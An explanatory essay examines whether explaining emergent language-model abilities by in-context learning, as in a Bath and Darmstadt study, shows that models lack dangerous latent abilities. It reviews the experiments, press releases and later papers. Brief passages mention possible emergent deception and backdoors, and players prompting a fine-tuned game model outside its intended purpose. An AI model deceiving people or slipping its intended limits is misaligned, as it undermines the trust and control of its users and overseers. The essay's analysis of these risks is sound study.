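# Does explaining emergence by in-context learning show that language models lack dangerous latent abilities?

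## Emergence, in-context learning and elicitation: the background

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. The largest can do things that smaller ones of the same design cannot, such as reliably adding three-digit numbers. Researchers call such abilities emergent, and since 2022 emergence has been one reason to think that a future model might turn out to be dangerous without warning. In August 2024 the University of Bath announced that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". It based this claim on a study by researchers at Bath and TU Darmstadt that had traced the apparently emergent abilities to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the text it receives. People disagree about whether this explanation supports the university's conclusion, and much of the disagreement is about what a few technical terms mean.

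### Training, prompts and two kinds of model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a token in OpenAI's GPT-3 covers about 0.7 of a word on average. During training, the model receives a stretch of text, much of it from the web, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, also called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion (175B), ten times as many as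 any comparable model before it.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed. A user supplies a text, the prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it can be awkward to use because it hasn't been trained to follow requests. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening of a news story for it to continue, it often treated the opening as a tweet and produced replies. To correct this, they put three complete news articles in the prompt first.

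In instruction tuning, developers train a base model further on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions. The model can then respond to a request without examples, often even when the task was not in the mixture. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, describe an early experiment in which instruction tuning made models of 8B parameters or fewer perform worse and helped only at around 100B, though another group soon got the benefit with an 11B model of a different architecture. Developers now add further stages, such as training on human preferences and training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

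### Learning from the prompt

A user can also get a model to do a particular task without changing its weights, by writing a few worked examples into the prompt and adding a new case for the model to complete. This is called in-context learning. A test with a few such examples is few-shot, and one with only an instruction or a question is zero-shot. For GPT-3, "a few" typically meant 10 to 100, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. Fine-tuning for a single task, the usual method before GPT-3, changes the weights and tends to need thousands of examples.

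Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" broadly enough to include prompts that contain only an instruction. Later writers mostly reserve it for prompts with examples. The difference matters because much of the argument over the Bath study is about how far a model that follows an instruction is doing the same thing as a model that follows examples.

A small case shows what in-context learning involves. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, gave LLaMA 3 70B Base, a base model from Meta, this prompt:

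1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

The model continued with 12, whereas ordinary addition gives 11, so it did not simply complete a familiar sum. Its answer fits the rule the examples follow, a + b + 1, which gives 5 and 20 where ordinary addition gives 4 and 19. The model gave this answer without being told the rule and without any change to its weights.

However, the two examples fit more than one rule. Rounding each sum up to the next multiple of five would also turn 4 into 5 and 19 into 20, and it would make the last answer 15. Something other than the prompt must have led the model to add one instead of rounding up. The obvious candidate is training, where small constant offsets were presumably more common. Bonial and colleagues use the term "prior" for a regularity that a model carries over from training in this way. Even in this simple case, the answer depends on both the prompt and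 the training, so it is reasonable to ask which of the two accounts for the ability.

In a 2020 footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one that it met in training. Their experiments suggested that it does learn in at least some cases. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover a word after someone had inserted a random space or punctuation mark between its letters. It succeeded on about 8% of words with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that such an artificial task appeared in the training text, though they could not be certain. Examples did not help GPT-3 to reverse the letters of a word, a task on which its score stayed below 1% however many examples the prompt contained.

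In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe in-context learning, at its most general, as a form of pattern completion. This description fits the cases above well enough, but it leaves open how much a model can do by completing patterns.

### Abilities that come with size

Most of the literature has adopted Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. An ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. As models get larger, performance stays at the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above chance. Wei and colleagues took the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" concerned changes in quantity that bring about changes in kind.

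Three-digit addition is the standard illustration of emergence. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that accuracy in the GPT-3 family is 1% for a model with 6B parameters, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. Accuracy rose by seven percentage points when model size roughly doubled, then by seventy-two when size increased about thirteenfold.

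To check whether the largest model had memorised the sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems in their test and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling memorised answers.

Such jumps are surprising because training itself goes so smoothly. The average loss falls along a predictable curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and companies plan investments around them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) compares this to the weather. Seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day, and likewise the loss over all text can fall steadily while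 the score on one narrow task changes abruptly. Researchers still disagree about whether the sharpest jumps are real or come from the choice of metric, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can hide gradual improvement.

The threshold is also a poor guide to what a model of a given size will do. In one benchmark, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance at 540B parameters without the changes Brown and colleagues had suggested, so a larger model than anyone had tried was enough. A PaLM model with only 62B parameters also beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another Google model, both more than twice as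 large, did not. Wei and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better training data and differences in architecture.

Most of the famous jumps come from few-shot tests. The 80% in three-digit addition is GPT-3's score with a full set of worked sums in the prompt; with a single example, the same model scored 65.5%. Wei and colleagues were open about this, and treated success under few-shot prompting as the ordinary case of an emergent ability. So from the start, the evidence for emergence was about what larger models do when the prompt contains examples, and a natural question was how much would remain without them.

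### How emergence became a safety worry

Arithmetic is harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that a harmful ability might emerge in the same way, absent from every small model on which researchers could safely experiment and present in the large one that a company then releases. Later that year, Wei and colleagues discussed "emergent risks" that might appear only in future models, including inadvertent deception, the synthesis of harmful content and backdoors, by which they meant weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

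Ganguli and colleagues had a second worry, easily confused with the first, about models that already exist. A language model accepts any text as input, so developers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and an ability may go unnoticed until somebody writes the prompt that brings it out. Their real-world example was AI Dungeon, a text game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right inputs would make it discuss any subject, so a product with one narrow purpose gave them access to the whole of GPT-3.

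Ganguli and colleagues also ran their own experiment, based on COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had published the records and COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 defendants from one Florida county. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants, with a few examples, and asked them to make the same prediction. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52B parameters, reached 63%, against 66% for COMPAS. When the description included the defendant's race, that model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Neither system predicts reoffending well, and the researchers attached heavy caveats to the data. Their point was that prompting revealed this ability, and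 its bias, in a model that nobody had built to predict crime.

This second worry remains even if every ability grows smoothly with model size, because testers won't see the trend in an ability they never thought to measure.

### Elicitation and what it draws out

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability, for example through a better-worded prompt, worked examples or light further training. In chain-of-thought prompting, a well-known method, the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, this beat ordinary prompting only in models of about 100B parameters or more. A more elaborate method is a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives the model tools and a memory and calls it repeatedly, so that it can, for instance, run a program, read the error message and try again.

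A latent ability is one that a model has but has not shown under the conditions tried so far. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability or the tester may have asked badly, and the tester cannot tell which from the failure alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise says that what an AI system can do depends in practice on the skill of the person instructing it, which makes it hard to be sure that an ability is absent. It recommends prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning to make the assessment more reliable. The concern here is with dangerous abilities, those whose use could cause severe harm, such as attacking computer networks.

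Propensity is what a model tends to do in given conditions, while ability is what it can do. A model that could write a working computer virus but declined every time anyone asked would have a high ability to write viruses and a low propensity to do so. The risk that a system will act harmfully of its own accord depends on both, but misuse by a criminal requires only the ability and a prompt that elicits it.

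### The question and two answers

If the Bath and Darmstadt researchers are right that in-context learning accounts for the abilities that seemed to emerge as language models got larger, does it follow that the models have no dangerous latent abilities?

One view is that explaining emergence by in-context learning does show that language models lack dangerous latent abilities, at least for the kind of models studied. On this view, larger models have become better at one familiar skill, following the examples or instructions in a prompt, and have not gained a new ability to reason. The argument is that a model does what its user has laid out for it, so there is no reason to expect an unforeseen ability to emerge and cause harm on its own.

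The other answer is that the conclusion does not follow. On this view, a model that can do a task when properly prompted has the ability to do it, and explaining how it does the task does not show that the ability is absent. Someone who holds this view can accept all the experimental results and still think they do not support everything in the announcement.

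## What the study found and what was announced

The study behind the announcement is *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva, Rachneet Sachdeva, Harish Tayyar Madabushi and Iryna Gurevych. Gurevych, who heads a language-processing lab at TU Darmstadt, led the work with Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath. The team posted a preprint in September 2023 and presented the study in August 2024 at the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the largest in the field.

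Most of the earlier evidence for emergence came from few-shot tests, and some came from instruction-tuned models. In either setting, a large model might do well on a logic task because it had become better at logic, or because it had become better at working out the task from the examples or the instruction. The earlier evidence did not separate these two explanations, and Lu and colleagues wanted to do so.

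### The tests

The team ran over 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks with 18 models, which ranged from 60 million to 175 billion parameters. These figures come from the team's own summary, quoted in *Linkpost*, which a reader of the preprint posted on the forum LessWrong a month later. According to Berti and colleagues, the models came from four families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's T5, Meta's LLaMA, and Falcon, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

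A model could be a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and a prompt could contain examples or not. That makes four conditions, with these results in outline:

| | No examples in the prompt | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Close to guessing on nearly all tasks | Can solve many of the tasks if it is large enough |
| Instruction-tuned model | Solves a range of tasks | Shows the jumps that earlier work called emergent |

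The argument depends mostly on the top left cell. If a large base model solved a task there and small ones did not, neither examples nor instruction tuning could explain the difference, so the ability would have come with size alone.

Bonial and colleagues, who include Tayyar Madabushi, illustrate the contrast between the two upper cells with a puzzle from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of test tasks. Five books stand on a shelf. The red book is to the right of the gray one, the black is to the left of the blue, the blue is to the left of the gray, and the purple is second from the right. The model has to name the leftmost book. The answer is black, because the order must be black, blue, gray, purple, red. Guessing would be right one time in five. Base models fail on problems like this when the prompt contains only the question, but can solve them when it also contains a few solved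 problems.

A base model may word a correct answer differently from the official one, and an exact-match test would count that answer as wrong. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) therefore used BERTScore accuracy, a more flexible measure from the original study that scores an answer by how close it is in meaning to the correct one. This makes it less likely that the base models failed only because of how they phrased their answers.

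### The results

Earlier work had classed 14 of the tasks as emergent. *Linkpost* reports that only 2 of these still showed emergence in base models given no examples. Berti and colleagues name two exceptions, presumably the same ones, and report that the models did only marginally better than random guessing on every other task.

The exceptions are Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests its command of the forms of language. Neither task calls for much reasoning. They help explain why the study's account of language models combines in-context learning, which covers most of the tasks, with memory and linguistic proficiency, which cover the rest.

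Instruction-tuned models were harder to explain, because they solve a range of tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues suggested that these models, like base models, use in-context learning, and that instruction tuning lets a plain request trigger it where a base model would need examples. Their evidence was that the tasks these models solved overlapped significantly, as Bonial and colleagues report, with those that base models solved when given examples. Another possible explanation is that instruction tuning had brought out a general ability to reason. On Lu and colleagues' account, in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, and a task seems to emerge at the critical point where in-context learning becomes powerful enough for it.

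The result for base models is a direct and fairly clear measurement. The overlap is weaker evidence, because two quite different processes could both succeed on easy tasks and fail on hard ones. Bonial and colleagues write only that in-context learning "may" drive the performance of instruction-tuned models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues have since tested the link between base and instruction-tuned models on a larger scale.

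The study does not show that language models only repeat what they have memorised. Bigoulaeva and colleagues explicitly reject that view and cite the original study in support. The authors accept that a base model can solve a new shelf puzzle after seeing a few solved ones, but they deny that this shows the kind of reasoning people worry about.

### The preprint and the published version

These descriptions draw on two versions of the study, eleven months apart, and some details may differ between them. The preprint's summary reports "over 1,000" experiments and Bonial and colleagues give 1,000 for the 2024 version, but the University of Bath wrote of "thousands". Bigoulaeva and colleagues say the 2024 version found apparently emergent behaviour in LLaMA-2 13B, which Meta released weeks before the preprint appeared. That model may have been among the original 18 models, or the team may have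 added it later.

The explanation also changed slightly. The preprint attributed the models' abilities to memory, in-context learning and a general ability to produce the statistically most likely next token. By August 2024, linguistic proficiency had replaced the third item. This is an improvement, because a language model predicts the next token in every task, so doing so cannot explain why it succeeds at some tasks and fails at others.

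None of this affects the central finding, which is the same in every account. It matters more for the authors' remarks about danger, because the strongest of these comes from the preprint and may be stated differently in the published version.

### "Complete lack of latent hazardous abilities"

According to the extracts in *Linkpost*, Lu and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the absence of evidence for emergence was "indicative of the complete lack of latent hazardous abilities in LLMs". They added that users could control LLMs, and called the result a significant step towards trusting the models.

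This treats a lack of evidence for something as evidence that it doesn't exist, which is sometimes reasonable. If someone searches a small room thoroughly for a dog and doesn't find one, there is probably no dog in it. How well the same reasoning works here depends on whether the experiments would have revealed a hazardous ability if there had been one. The tasks that the various accounts mention concern Hindu tradition, invented words, books on a shelf and social situations. Success or failure at these is some evidence about a model's reasoning, but very little about whether it can find a weakness in a computer network.

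The extracts also contain a weaker claim, that the ability to follow instructions "does not imply the possibility of latent hazardous abilities that could be dangerous". This is easier to accept. A model's skill at following instructions doesn't prove that it has dangerous abilities or that it lacks them, just as a cook's skill at following recipes doesn't show whether they can invent a dish. The weaker claim removes one reason for worry, but it falls short of the stronger claim that there is nothing to worry about.

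Both claims depend on a distinction between following instructions and having an "inherent ability" to solve a problem. The forum poster admitted to finding this distinction confusing, and Tayyar Madabushi replied with an example. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it becomes very good at this. He wrote that the model then has the computational capability to do that task, but this doesn't show that it has developed reasoning abilities beyond what it was trained for, and it would probably do badly on other tasks that need logic. So "inherent ability" seems to mean a general ability that carries over to new tasks, and a model could lack it and still be very good at one dangerous task.

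The preprint also contained an argument that is in tension with the reassuring ones. According to the forum post, the authors argued that training on human preferences will never fully align a model with what its developers want. Such training in effect gives the model a long list of things not to say, without changing its underlying way of handling a task. If that is right, developers have less control over a model than the phrase "controllable by the user" suggests.

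### Two press releases on one day

On 12 August 2024 both universities announced the study, in noticeably different terms.

The University of Bath (2024) announced that ChatGPT and other large language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore pose no existential threat to humanity. It said that because the models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, they "remain inherently controllable, predictable and safe". It added that developers could keep deploying them "without safety concerns", although people might still misuse them. The university also predicted that as models grew, they would write more sophisticated language and follow detailed prompts better, but were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills".

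Most of the quotations in the release are from Tayyar Madabushi. He described the fear that larger models might acquire "hazardous abilities including reasoning and planning", and said the study showed that it was "not valid" to fear a model doing something completely unexpected and dangerous. He supported dealing with existing misuse, such as fake news and fraud, but thought it "premature to enact regulations based on perceived existential threats".

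He describes reasoning and planning as hazardous abilities in themselves. Because the study did look for signs of reasoning, this wording makes his conclusion seem closer to what the experiments tested than it is. A hazardous ability usually means something more specific, such as breaking into computer systems, and reasoning is at most one of the things that would help with it.

The release also changed the meaning of two technical terms. It described emergent abilities as the ability to complete tasks that a model has never come across, which drops the comparison between small and large models in Wei and colleagues' definition. It described in-context learning as the "ability to follow instructions", followed by the abbreviation ICL in brackets, although elsewhere it used the term to mean completing tasks from a few examples. The study offers evidence for a connection between following instructions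 and following examples, but a reader of the release would take them to be the same thing by definition.

TU Darmstadt gave its own announcement a more cautious headline, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024). The university reported no evidence that language models were beginning to develop general "intelligent" behaviour, and said they had instead acquired a superficial skill at following relatively simple instructions. It mentioned the fear that models might escape human control only as background, and made no claim about existential threats. The "(yet)" allows that later models may be different, which the forecast from Bath almost rules out.

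Both releases include the same statement from Gurevych, which Bath placed at the end. "However, our results do not mean that AI is not a threat at all," she said. She said the team had shown that the emergence of complex thinking skills associated with particular threats "is not supported by evidence".

Her disagreement with her co-author seems small. The only continuing risk she named was fake news, which he also named, and she thought future research should turn to risks of that sort. She did not say that an existential threat remained possible. But her description of the result as a lack of evidence for complex thinking fits the experiments better than the statement in the Bath release that the tests had "clearly demonstrated the absence" of complex reasoning.

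### The policy post

Tayyar Madabushi repeated the conclusion and the wider claims for policymakers in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, a post on the University of Bath's policy blog. He wrote that language models do not pose an existential threat and that there is no evidence that such a threat is imminent. He allowed that a completely different technology might pose one in the future, but saw no indication that this was likely or even possible.

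The post gives a reason, missing from the press release, for thinking that in-context learning rules out autonomy. To complete a task from examples, a model needs the examples to make clear what it should do. Tayyar Madabushi argued that language models need the same clarity from a prompt for all but the most obvious tasks. On this argument, a system that needs its task spelled out does not start projects of its own. He took the models' tendency to produce fluent falsehoods as a further sign that they follow instructions without reasoning about them.

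He was worried about other dangers. Propagandists could now produce fake news in perfect English at almost no cost, and he wrote that the threat to democratic systems could not be overstated. He suggested that social media platforms might make posts less visible unless verified sources backed them. He objected to policy that neglects existing risks to deal with hypothetical ones.

### What the press and the government made of it

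Many news outlets followed Bath's wording, and several widened the subject from language models to AI in general. The study covered 18 language models and no other kind of AI. The Express Tribune's *New study states AI does not pose existential threat to humanity* (2024) appeared two days after the release, and The Engineer published *New study says AI poses no existential threat to humanity*. Two weeks after the release, the Inquirer's technology site published *AI systems are not a catastrophic threat to humans*. GZERO Media's *Is the existential threat of AI overblown?* said that AI systems could not "eventually grow smart enough to kill us all", and that perhaps everyone could now relax.

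New Atlas presented "controllable, predictable and safe" as the researchers' own words, but in the release the phrase appears in the university's text, not in a quotation. The site did report that the team still saw dangers in fraud and fake news. In Germany, heise online's article *Study* was closer to the Darmstadt release. Its headline was that language models are still a long way from human thinking, and it reported that the team did not want to rule out a threat from AI.

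The University of Bath has also pointed to the British government's interest in the study. According to the introduction to Tayyar Madabushi's policy post, a government discussion paper included the study and was one of the foundations for discussion at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That paper, *Frontier AI*, cites the study in a footnote, alongside two other works, to support a single claim, that language models often solve complex problems with rules of thumb too simple to work on other, similar problems.

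That sentence comes from a passage on the limitations of current systems, not one on existential threats or hidden abilities. The UK government cited a different paper when it discussed whether sudden jumps in ability are real. In that paper, Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the apparent jumps to the choice of metric. The government concluded that nobody can reliably predict which specific abilities a model will gain from more computing power. It also warned that models may be more capable than tests indicate, because better prompts, tools and scaffolds can improve their performance after release. The government had only the preprint at that point, and evidently saw no reason in it to call language models predictable.

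### The inference step by step

No single statement sets out the whole argument from the experiments to the headline. The rough reconstruction below draws on the preprint, the Bath release and the policy post. Each step is in italics, followed by a note on whether the experiments test it.

1. *Without examples, base models fail at the tasks that had seemed emergent, except where memory or a grasp of grammar is enough.* The experiments test this directly, and it is the best-supported step. It holds for the models and tasks in the study.

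2. *Instruction-tuned models succeed without examples because instruction tuning allows a plain request to set off in-context learning.* The experiments test this in part. They show that the two kinds of model tend to solve the same tasks, and the shared cause is the authors' explanation of that pattern.

3. *In-context learning, memory and linguistic proficiency therefore account for what language models can do, and there is no emergent reasoning.* This generalises from 22 tasks to everything a model might do. It also assumes that working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new case does not count as reasoning, which is a decision about how to use the word and not something an experiment could find. Gurevych's statement goes about this far and no further.

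4. *A model that works in this way does only what its user has specified.* The authors add this step. The experiments measured how often models gave the right answer to a set task. They did not give a model an open-ended goal and watch how it went about it.

5. *Language models therefore have no latent hazardous abilities, and are controllable and predictable.* The authors add this too. It would need either tests of hazardous tasks or an argument that no such task could be solved by following instructions or examples. "Predictable" needs an argument of its own, because if in-context learning becomes powerful enough for a task only at some critical size, somebody still has to be able to say in advance what that size is.

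6. *Larger models will not be different in this respect.* This is a forecast. The largest model in the study had 175 billion parameters, and the study could only measure models that existed at the time.

7. *Only an ability that nobody foresaw, and that a model used of its own accord, could make language models an existential threat.* The argument needs this assumption, but none of the statements defends it. Tayyar Madabushi and the University of Bath both accept that people can misuse language models, so they would have to show that misuse could never be severe enough to count. They would also have to deal with models that scaffolds turn into agents, which Bonial and colleagues expressly leave outside the scope of their later account.

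8. *Language models therefore pose no existential threat to humanity.*

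## The case that in-context learning leaves no hidden dangerous abilities

The 2024 press release gave only a brief argument for moving from how language models solve tasks to what they could never do. The researchers have developed a fuller argument in several later papers.

The argument starts from what a user does when writing a prompt with examples. For the altered sums, someone had to think of the rule a + b + 1 and work out two cases before LLaMA 3 could complete a third. Bonial and colleagues hold that the person has done the hard part by finding the generalisation that the examples share, and that the model only has to follow it. They add that examples limit a model to doing a task in much the way they do, so in-context learning cannot produce reasoning that a user hasn't already demonstrated.

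If a large model has learned one general skill, following a pattern that someone lays out for it, then it can do only the tasks that people have thought to lay out. It would have no further skills to worry about, because the user supplies the task each time. If it had instead learned arithmetic, logic and social judgement as separate skills, it would be reasonable to wonder what else it had learned that nobody had tested.

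Tayyar Madabushi's policy post uses social situations as an example. Language models can answer questions about them without being specifically trained to, and earlier researchers took this to mean that the models "knew" about social life. He argues that the models can do this because they have become better at following instructions. He calls the difference between following instructions and having an inherent ability to solve problems "subtle but significant". He advises users to spell out what they want, because a model left to reason through a complex task without clear instructions will probably make mistakes.

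The argument is strongest when the prompt contains examples and noticeably weaker when it contains only an instruction. A user can ask which of five books is leftmost without knowing the answer or how to find it. The prompt then includes no solved puzzle, so it is hard to say that the user has supplied the generalisation. Instruction-tuned models can answer requests like this, and they are the models most people use. The argument therefore needs evidence that following an instruction is much the same as following examples.

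### Ninety instruction-tuned models

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for that connection in January 2025. They instruction-tuned three base models, LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, to produce 90 models. Because they did the tuning themselves, they knew which tasks each model had been tuned on. Their main training mixture came from 37 datasets in FLAN, a collection of standard language tests rewritten as instructions. They trained each model for one pass over 20,000 examples.

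They also trained a variant called SampleGen, which writes two worked examples of a task before it answers. The purpose was to separate understanding an instruction from solving the task. If SampleGen can turn a bare request into suitable examples, and a base model can then use those examples, an instruction might work by standing in for examples. The team compared five settings:

| Setting | Model | What the prompt contains |
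|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Base model | The question only (the control) |
| Gold Pipeline | Base model | The question and real worked examples |
| FLAN Direct | Instruction-tuned model | The question only |
| SampleGen Direct | Model tuned to write examples before answering | The question only |
| SampleGen Pipeline | Base model | The question and examples written by SampleGen |

Here are some of the results for LLaMA-2 13B, as percentages averaged over three training runs:

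| Test | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, real examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 25 | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Ordering puzzles (Logical Deduction) | 20 | 18.9 | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
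| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |

The first four tests belong to a group of six that were unlike anything in the tuning data. The instruction-tuned and base models perform very similarly on this group. Both do well on social situations and school maths, do slightly better than guessing on ordering puzzles, and fail to track the objects. On the other two tests, both score close to chance. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models can solve only tasks that base models can solve from examples.

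That holds for the six unfamiliar tests but not for QNLI. On QNLI, the base model gains nothing from examples, while the tuned model scores about 12 points above guessing. The tuning data did not include QNLI, but it did include closely related tests. Tuning on those tests evidently gave the model something that examples in the prompt did not, a possibility the authors allow for when they mention the "added influence" of the tuning data.

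The school maths questions were multiple choice, so a model that picked options at random would get about a quarter of them right. The base model's score of 0.7% suggests that it mostly failed to answer in the required form, and that the examples helped partly by showing it what kind of answer to give.

With examples written by SampleGen, a model that had received only the question, the base model still scored 54.1% on social situations and 52.0% on school maths. Bigoulaeva and colleagues present this as evidence that instruction tuning lets a model generalise to new tasks appropriately. The result also raises a difficulty for the argument about users. No person wrote the examples, so a user's grasp of the pattern cannot explain the base model's success.

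### How strong the correlation is

The team measured agreement between settings with the Spearman rank correlation. This ranks the tests from lowest to highest score in each of two settings and compares the two orders. If d is the difference between a test's two ranks and n is the number of tests, the coefficient without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 when the orders match exactly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report statistically significant correlations between instruction-tuned models and base models given examples, for all three models they started from.

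The averaged scores for LLaMA-2 13B allow a rough check, though it may not reproduce the team's coefficients exactly. Across all 21 tests, the correlation between FLAN Direct and the base model with real examples is about 0.68. But it is about 0.46 even between FLAN Direct and the base model without examples, which can do hardly any of the tasks. The mixture of tests inflates both numbers, since even a model that guesses will score higher on a test with two options than on one with seven. For the 14 tests that measure accuracy against a known guessing rate, subtracting that rate from each score gives correlations of about 0.70 with examples and 0.35 without. So the different guessing rates don't fully explain the correlation, although 14 tests are too few to put much weight on the exact numbers.

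A smaller experiment compared versions of the model tuned on tasks more or less similar to MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A version trained only to generate text scored 37.6%. Adding language-understanding tasks, but none that involved inference, raised this to 51.2%, and adding MNLI itself raised it to 64.8%, though the trend was not statistically significant. In these experiments, FLAN's scores correlated at 0.776 with SampleGen's and at 0.713 with those of the base model using SampleGen's examples. The correlation between SampleGen and the base model using its examples was only 0.357 and not significant. One might have expected that pair to agree most closely, since the same model wrote the examples and answered the questions, but each correlation rests on only twelve pairs of scores, from four models on three test sets.

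Both kinds of model also did worse when the team made the prompt harder to read. On social situations, the most convoluted of six rewordings lowered the base model's score with examples from 63.7% to 48.0% and the tuned model's from 61.1% to 52.8%. Both fell to about the level of guessing when the team translated the prompt into Scottish Gaelic. These drops would be expected if both models depend on familiar language, but many people who reason well in English would show them too.

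The results for Mistral are less helpful. Its FLAN version scored 1.9% on school maths, compared with 62.3% for the base model with examples. According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, the FLAN version tended to add stray text and emojis, which made its answers hard to score. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the two LLaMA-2 models.

### From a correlation to a limit

The correlation is one step in the argument for the "inherent limits" in the title of the January 2025 paper. Earlier research suggests that base models solve tasks by extrapolating from their pretraining data, the text they learned from before any tuning. An instruction-tuned model has the same pretraining data as its base model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that if the two also do well and badly on the same tasks, the pretraining data probably limits them both, with some further influence from the tuning data.

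The hypothesis that instruction tuning adds nothing fundamentally new to a model is reasonable and has separate support. Ghosh and colleagues reported in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) that instruction tuning "fails to enhance knowledge or skills". When they trained only a small set of added weights, the model learned little more than how to begin a response and what style to use. When they trained all the weights, the model lost some of its knowledge. If they are right, an instruction-tuned model's skills come mostly from pretraining, and the base model already had those skills even though it did not show them when asked directly.

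A correlation is not enough to support the rest of the argument. A runner's and a cyclist's times over the same twenty hills will correlate because steep hills slow both of them down, even though cycling is not a kind of running. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how good either model is, and it could be perfect despite a large gap in their scores. On SNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, the base model with examples scored 37.0% and the instruction-tuned model scored 80.7%. The paper doesn't compare the scores directly because the tuned models had seen far more relevant data. That is fair when the question is how the models work, but the gap would matter to someone worried about danger.

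The correlation also cannot show where the limit lies. The study used only existing tests, none of which concerned a dangerous task. Even if pretraining data sets a firm boundary, harmful tasks could easily fall inside it, because the data includes much of the web, including programming manuals and security research. Bigoulaeva and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation from so much text is "undeniably powerful", but they conclude that fears of an existential threat are overstated because models can extend existing patterns but cannot make truly novel inferences. This conclusion assumes that a severe danger would require a truly novel inference.

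The later papers describe the result more firmly than the study did. In *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) call the two kinds of performance "strictly correlated" and take this to suggest a single underlying mechanism, but the study found only a significant correlation.

### Context-directed extrapolation

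That proposed mechanism is context-directed extrapolation, which Bonial and colleagues introduced in a position paper first posted in May 2025. Extrapolating means using a relationship found in known data to estimate values beyond it, as when someone extends a line on a graph. On their account, a language model extrapolates in a similar way from its training priors, and the prompt determines which priors it uses. Examples in the prompt select the priors in a base model, while an instruction alone can select them in an instruction-tuned model.

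The account is meant to explain three kinds of result. If a task closely resembles the training data, the model can answer from memory. If the task is less familiar but the prompt directs the model to relevant priors, the model extrapolates and often succeeds. If the prompt doesn't do this, or the training data contained nothing relevant, the model produces statistically likely text, which may be fluent but false.

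Bonial and colleagues support this with earlier experiments on in-context learning. In one, researchers gave models sequences of random tokens in which A was followed by B. When A appeared again, the models continued with B. Memory cannot explain this, because the sequences were random. But later work found that models do this less reliably when the tokens are rare in the training data, so even this apparently abstract skill depends partly on training. Other researchers gave models film reviews with the labels for positive and negative swapped, or replaced by "Foo" and "Bar", and the models could still classify new reviews by the new labels. Bonial and colleagues think the models are completing patterns in the same way here, but with ideas such as sentiment instead of single tokens.

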